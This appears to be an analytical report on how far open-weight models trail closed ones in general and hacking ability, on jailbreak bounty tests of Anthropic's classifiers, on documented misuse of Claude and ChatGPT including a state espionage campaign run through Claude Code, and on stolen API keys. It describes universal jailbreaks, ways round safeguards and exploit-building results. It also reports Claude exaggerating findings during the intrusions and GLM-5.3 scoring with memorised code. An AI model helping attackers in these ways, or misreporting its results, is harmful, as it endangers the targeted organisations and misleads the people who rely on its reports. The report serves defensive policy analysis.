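An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026) measured it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days, because a model's lag grows by one day every day after its release.

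By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. K3's weights came out in late July, so by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it, K3 was more than six months behind. Because each model's lag grows after release, the average lag over the whole year is longer than the lag at release.

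Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

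Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap depends on how it defines "significantly". It recalculates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 per cent of them, which is generous to open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Closed models had passed that score in November 2025, when Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro raised the record from about 150 to 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind on the best estimates. But the two models' ranges of uncertainty overlap, so K2.6 may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model. If Epoch AI required a strictly higher best estimate, the average gap would be six months instead of four.

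Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This figure is often confused with the gap between closed and downloadable models, but it compares countries, and some Chinese models are closed while some American ones have open weights.

### One model, four lags

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, twice Epoch AI's average. Its method comes from school testing. CAISI treats each AI model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ, and assumes that

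probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's published scale, every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 per cent chance.

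AISI tested the same DeepSeek model on hacking, and DeepSeek published results of its own. Together they give four different lags.

| Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
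| CAISI's tests in five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The difference between the first row and the last probably comes more from the choice of tests than from a faulty set-up, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science test GPQA. DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent on GPQA and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 97 and 100. When all good models score near the maximum, a small difference in score can hide a large difference in ability. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

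Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, shows a similar pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 4 points below the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a public set of software problems and 18 points below it on PortBench.

One likely reason is that developers train their models with the public benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI mentions evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers pursue public scores more aggressively. It warns that its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason. But PortBench tests long programming jobs rather than exam questions, so a low score may reflect a real weakness at that kind of work and have little to do with training data.

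### Four to seven months on hacking

AISI's range of four to seven months combines results from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. A technically minded novice could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

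The other test is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and because a model may stall from either a lack of hacking skill or an inability to follow a long plan.

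Both lags are shorter than the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could try about 70 times with DeepSeek's model for the price of one attempt with Opus, but repeated attempts don't help if the model can never complete one of the steps.

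### Kimi K3

In general tests, Kimi K3 came closer to the leading closed models than GLM-5.2 had. Clark writes in *Import AI 465* that it typically matches or trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmarks that the big closed developers use. Its hacking results were much weaker. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together in July, a week after its launch.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
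|---|---|---|
| Software flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The first row comes from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code, along with the patch that fixes each one. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for intermediate achievements, such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't have access to. The highest achievement is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the flaws.

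K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which is less reassuring because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulation has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded network would be harder to attack.

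K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers can't do that. For someone planning a crime, a weaker model that cooperates may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses, so a lag in ability can overstate how long attackers are delayed.

Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the benchmarks in a way that hurt its performance elsewhere. He co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the hacking results are consistent with his suspicion. Moonshot may also not have worked much on hacking. Its earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was just as uneven. CAISI found it slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93 per cent to 92, but far behind on a set of hacking challenges, 40 to 74. If a lack of work explains the gap in hacking, the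 gap could close quickly once a developer decided to work on it.

K3's size is another obstacle to misuse. Even at half a byte per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model takes more. Few individuals own such a machine, but others can rent one or pay a hosting company that runs open-weight models. A hosting company can choose to screen requests, so the host, not Moonshot, has some control over how people who can't set up a private server use the model.

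### GLM-5.3 and the autumn measurements

The finding that open-weight models couldn't build complete attacks on ExploitBench held for about three weeks. On August 14 Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3, and ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent, more than double its predecessor's. CAISI didn't run this test, so the score isn't directly comparable with K3's 32 per cent. But 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code to be more than double its predecessor's.

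*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close but not equal. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so an open-weight model came near it in a little over four months.

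Broader tests show a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. So Z.ai seems to have caught up faster at building attacks than at hacking in general.

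Pogorelec's report also gives a reason to distrust some of these scores. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The original programs were evidently in the model's training data, and code it reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successes Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it distorts the comparison between models less than it distorts the scores.

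In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, hadn't yet delivered to users. The fixes were too recent for the model to have memorized how to exploit the flaws. It worked out the flaw from each fix, then built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the same approach failed on Chrome, though better prompting or a stronger model might change that.

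### Is the gap closing?

AISI's figures suggest that it is, at least for hacking. Epoch AI's figures suggest the gap in general ability widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that both kinds of average miss the pattern. Once every good model does well on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, so a single set of tests can't cover several years. Cloutier and colleagues instead divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. A closed developer jumps ahead at the start of each era, and the others work out how it did so. By their measure, open-weight models have caught up with the first closed model of each new era in half the time it took in the previous era. But that trend rests on only two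 comparisons between eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks partly by taste.

A trend line can also be badly wrong. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on December 3. He didn't take that date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka published on the predicted day, when the gap on a related index from the same firm was 93 days.

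The gap looks smaller or larger depending on whether a closed or a downloadable model came out last. On September 1, after the release of K3 and GLM-5.3, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put it at five points on Epoch AI's index, down from an average of eight earlier in the year. Then in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. Mozilla also fitted data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can finish half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as downloadable models could. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the ratio corresponds to a lag of about 4.4 months.

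All these estimates can miss models that developers keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public results. The leading developers' research lead is therefore probably longer than the published lags. This makes little difference to attackers, who can't use an unreleased model. Defenders benefit from the extra lead only if the developer gives them early access.

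### What a few months are worth

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic tried to use that time when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. Fasano and colleagues say the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and that this gave them a head start of several months.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's developer fixes it and users install the fix. The Firefox experiment shows why installation matters. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so a burst of fixes gives them many new opportunities against everyone who hasn't updated. The delay may have made popular, automatically updated programs much safer while doing little for old equipment that nobody maintains. The share of affected machines with the fixes installed by August would be a better measure of protection than the number of vulnerabilities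 found.

Some defenders may also be unable to use the time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, replies that defenders benefit from open-weight models too, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work within days and most hospitals don't. Four months is probably enough for a large software company, but not for an organisation that replaces its systems every ten years.

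### Chips or answers

Export controls on chips could lengthen the lag if it comes mostly from a lack of computing power, but defences against copying would do more if followers depend mainly on other models' answers. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot might take longer between major releases if it relied on computing power abroad and lost access to it.

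A slower schedule would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the leaders as before. Suppose a new model is three months behind at release and stays the best open-weight model until its successor arrives. With six months between releases, the lag rises from three months to nine and averages six. With a year between releases, it rises from three months to 15 and averages nine. Other developers would shorten the wait by releasing their own models, as Z.ai did in August, but Chinese developers might face the same chip shortage.

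However, computing power can't be the whole explanation. Amazon has far better access to chips than Moonshot, yet Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Moonshot's best model, according to Raschka's figures. Amazon may have used only a small part of its computing power on Ergo, but then the lag would be due to its priorities rather than its supply of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which CAISI found similar to V4 Pro, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, though that figure is speculative. On these rough numbers, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the computing. If better methods cut the computing needed threefold a year, as the earlier lag calculation assumed, they explain a factor of about 2.2. The remaining factor of about three could be due to distillation, but also to unusually good engineering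 or an error in the GPT-5 estimate.

GLM-5.3 is a harder case for the view that chips determine how fast models improve. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-weight base model as GLM-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The gains therefore came from later training, which can include reinforcement learning on Z.ai's own chips and training on answers from other developers' models. Anthropic has accused Z.ai of collecting hacking skills from American models before the release, but nobody outside Z.ai knows how much those models' answers contributed.

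The supply of chips probably determines how often a follower can train a new base model, while later training, with or without copied answers, determines how much it gets out of that model before training the next one. The two causes may be no easier to separate over the next year, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and American companies are also tightening their defences against copying. If the lag grows in 2027, either could be the reason.

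## Safeguard tests and reports of misuse through hosted models

Until an open-weight model catches up, someone who wants a leading model's most dangerous abilities has to get them from a hosted service that is supposed to refuse such requests. Developers and governments have tested how much effort it takes to get past these refusals with a jailbreak, and providers' misuse reports describe what people have done with hosted models.

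### Paying people to break Claude

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses two extra AI models to monitor a conversation with Claude. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it and cuts it off if it becomes harmful. Both are trained on examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

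Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert who wanted to build a chemical or biological weapon would need one, because they would have many questions and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. This standard suits beginners, but an expert stuck on one step may need only one answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's blog post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours in total. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give,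 and nobody got more than six answered in full detail. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

A later version was more practical. It raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing needs by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

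In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break the safeguards on a version of Claude for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. In the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that was borderline universal.

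Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

However, the total of 3,700 hours makes the defence look stronger than it was, because a skilled attacker needs far less time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers found four universal jailbreaks against a system of the same design and estimated that these took them an average of 27 hours each.

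The follow-up compares that design with two newer ones. A weakness counted as serious if exploiting it produced harmful detail on more than five of eight questions.

| Defence | Attackers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
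| A cheap first check, then a careful second one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

The single classifier's advantage could be partly luck. At the original design's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four serious weaknesses, but if weaknesses occur at random, two or fewer would turn up about one time in five. Although the last row shows zero, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

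The newest version adds a check on the model's internal activity. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak for it. It flags 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and costs a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier. Based on the earlier figures, that is roughly 1 per cent of the cost of running the model, so a developer can afford to check every request.

A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the science test GPQA under two attacks that had beaten the older design. Its score fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one and 32.3 per cent under the other. They find the gap between the two scores worrying because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that damage the answers less.

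### Ten minutes or seven hours

Independent testers have had more success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the loss that Cunningham and colleagues measured is evidently avoidable.

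Bypassing safeguards now takes more effort. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. It took an expert 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards using a weakness that was already public, while the second system took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

Other systems and subjects have much weaker protection. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) red team, which attacks models to test them, says that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others' take about five hours. AISI often finds it much easier to get forbidden answers on subjects other than biological weapons, and models answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models aren't necessarily safer. In a public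 competition, general ability explained only about a tenth of the differences in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concludes that how well a model resists attacks depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into defending it.

Testers could still get past safeguards in 2026. In February AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May The Star reported that an unnamed AI system had given AISI's testers a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home. Separately, the testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from ChatGPT. The six hours in 2026 and seven in 2025 don't show a decline, because the subjects differ. As automated attacks improve, the time an expert needs to break a model's safeguards will become a poorer measure of how well the model is protected.

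### An espionage campaign run with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming assistant, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

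Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a way in, and a human operator then spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the results.

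Claude's safeguards didn't prevent any of this at the start, but the group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the victims. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had been active before then.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures how the work was divided and doesn't show what the hackers could have done without Claude. They mostly used standard open-source security tools, and a well-funded state group can presumably hire people who know how to use them. Claude also hindered them at times by exaggerating its findings and reporting passwords that didn't work. The group probably gained more in speed and scale than in skill, and less skilled attackers would benefit more from the same help.

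### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 per cent had used Claude for tasks such as writing malware. Only 6.5 per cent had used it for the harder task of moving through a network after breaking in. The least skilled users tried about 16 attack techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled, so the number of techniques is no longer a good indicator of a hacker's own ability.

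Using its own risk score, Anthropic rated 33 per cent of these users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 per cent in the second. The sample includes only users whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail, so the rise may reflect a real change, better detection of serious hackers, or both.

Anthropic's September 2026 report adds cases up to August. One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 political and media organisations and broke into at least 14. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio hardly needed a jailbreak, because each conversation on its own looked like ordinary role-play.

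All these cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on the stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says their safeguards greatly reduce what a hacker could do with the models. That is encouraging, but Fable had been on sale for only about two months by the end of August, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

Propaganda seems to benefit less from access to a leading model, since writing more posts doesn't help much if nobody follows the accounts. OpenAI's threat report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One produced posts blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so both groups used virtual private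 networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Most of their posts got little or no response, and OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest of six categories for how far such campaigns spread.

### Rented access and downloaded weights

A jailbreak of a hosted model may give a user access for only a few days, because the provider can usually read the requests afterwards, close the account and fix the weakness.

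Someone who trains the refusals out of a downloaded model only has to do it once, and the developer cannot see or undo the change. Some open-weight models, including Kimi K3, offered so little resistance in hacking tests that a user might not need to alter them.

Hosted access can also help investigators by showing a provider, and through it a government, activities in which the model plays only a small part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help editing reports on covert campaigns. The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and OpenAI matched some of the claims to posts on public websites. If the user had edited the reports with a model on a private computer, OpenAI would not have seen them.

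Providers don't always have such records, because some business customers buy a service with "zero data retention", which doesn't keep the content of requests. Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude had used such a service to hide the virologists' questions. AISI warns that letting customers fine-tune a model through an API may also create weaknesses.

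### What a ban can't undo

Revoking a user's access to a model doesn't undo what they have already done with it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the hackers appear to have handed their access to victims' networks to other teams, who could continue without Claude. Criminals in the September report took about three hours to get from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Anthropic took ten days to trace and ban the espionage accounts, which would have been too slow to stop a break-in like that.

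Users who lose access to a hosted model also keep whatever they built with it. One China-based researcher used Claude to write about 16 software modules for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences, and tested them on a scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher had connected the software to a second AI model on an internal network. After Anthropic's ban, the researcher could no longer use Claude to improve the software, but still had the software and a model to run with it.

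Banned users may soon regain access. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the virology platform's accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks that connected it to Claude. The operator had access again within days and was using new identities within weeks. A ban therefore delays and inconveniences a determined user, and it gives the provider more evidence if it recognises the user when they return.

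### Where a refused user goes next

The virology platform's developer also set it up to use another company's more permissive model for prompts that Claude would reject. Claude's safeguards worked as intended, but the user turned to another model. Anthropic told the affected companies, but a warning helps only if they tighten their own safeguards.

OpenAI's February report describes a refusal that seems to have made even less difference. In October 2025 the user linked to law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports from the user mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, though OpenAI doesn't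 show that the user planned this campaign with them. People can also plan smear campaigns without AI. The posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention.

Refusals matter more when the user has no good alternative. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic judges that they provided mostly clerical help, and much less of it than a stronger model would have. This is Anthropic's own estimate, but it fits the models' known limits. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them, which suggests that a better substitute was hard to find or didn't seem worth the trouble.

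How much capability a safeguard keeps from an attacker therefore depends on the best other model that will answer the request. By autumn 2026, hackers already had access to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and left their other abilities intact, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. Someone with suitable data may be able to restore the missing ability.

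Better classifiers can't prevent all misuse of hosted models either, because much dangerous research looks like useful research. Anthropic checked 30 days of Claude use linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In one case outside that check, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system. The classifiers let it through because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. In two further cases, researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, and the classifiers mostly allowed this by design.

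Anthropic concludes that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. A vaccine laboratory could then get help that an anonymous customer couldn't. But vetting works only if the person using an account is the one the provider approved. The customer behind the smallpox-related application had reached Claude through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated people.

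## Stolen keys, intruders and stolen weights

Vetting customers also fails if someone else uses an approved account without its owner knowing. A program identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, and the provider answers any request that carries a valid key. A thief can use the model at the key owner's expense, even from a country where the provider doesn't sell it. The provider's filters still apply, and the owner or the provider can cancel the key once they notice the theft, but nobody can cancel a stolen copy of the weights.

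### Leaked keys

Programmers often leave keys in code they put online. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a security company's study of public code on GitHub, counted 1,275,105 newly leaked keys and other credentials for AI services in 2025, 81 per cent more than in 2024. Over the year, 3.2 per cent of the code changes written with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, exposed a credential, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public changes, though Claude Code's rate had fallen to about the human rate by December.

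Many of these credentials don't give access to a leading closed model. The count includes credentials for search tools and other services that programmers build around models. About 113,000 of the keys were for DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models, so a thief who uses one saves on computing but gains little capability that wasn't already available. A stolen key for the routing service OpenRouter is more useful because it can give access to models from many developers. OpenRouter keys were the fastest-growing type of leak on GitGuardian's list.

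Leaked credentials can keep working for years. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, over 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. That figure covers all kinds of credentials, and the owner of a stolen AI key may notice sooner because the bill goes up.

### What stolen access costs the owner

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for the security company Sysdig, was the first account of this kind of theft. Attackers had stolen credentials for a cloud account and tried to use them to reach Claude. Their software could test stolen credentials on ten AI services, and other evidence suggested that they planned to sell the access to other criminals.

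Brucato calculated the most that such a theft could cost the owner in a day. Amazon's cloud service let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2 in each region, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens. A thief who hit that limit all day in four regions would run up a bill of

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

This figure is a hypothetical worst case. The news site CyberInsider reports a later Sysdig estimate of over $100,000 a day. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* mentions an organisation whose actual bill reached nearly $1 million before it discovered and stopped the fraud.

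A thief could also use a stolen account to collect training data, which Brucato mentions as a possible motive. At the limit in his calculation, the account would process 2.9 billion tokens a day, exceeding the 6.4 billion tokens in DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set in a little over two days, though some of the tokens would be questions. The owner would probably notice a bill that size, so a long copying campaign needs steadier access, such as the resellers' accounts that Chinese companies used to copy Claude.

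### Who sells it and who buys it

Okta, which makes login software, found that sellers get their access by opening accounts under false pretences or hijacking real ones. Criminals can hijack an account with an API key or a session token, the code that keeps a user logged in. Malware steals both from infected computers, and Okta found them for sale in bundles of stolen login data.

Illicit access sometimes sells for 70 to 90 per cent less than a standard subscription. But according to SecurityBrief, Google found that demand for stolen credentials for Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had risen sharply and that average prices had more than doubled within a year.

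*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace that offered unauthorised access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 per cent off. Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, set up decoy systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. But the attackers were mostly looking for unprotected AI servers that organisations run themselves, often with open-weight models. Someone who breaks into such a server gets free computing but no closed model. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), an article for Sysdig, says that new investigations have confirmed Sysdig's prediction of a black market, but the main one it describes is Cohen and Fogel's. Both companies sell protection against these attacks.

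Many buyers probably just want a cheap chatbot. Zhang and colleagues point out that official prices can be too high for students and individual researchers, and that others live in regions the providers don't serve. Other buyers want to get around bans or sanctions, and stolen access lets them evade controls that the provider or a government imposed deliberately.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

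In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content through the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group stole keys from several customers and used them to make thousands of harmful images. Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys.

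Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. Grande (2025) reported in *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security* that a judge also authorised Microsoft to seize a website it considered instrumental to the scheme. Masada explains in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the group's access when it discovered the misuse, and wanted the website for evidence about who was behind the operation and how they made money.

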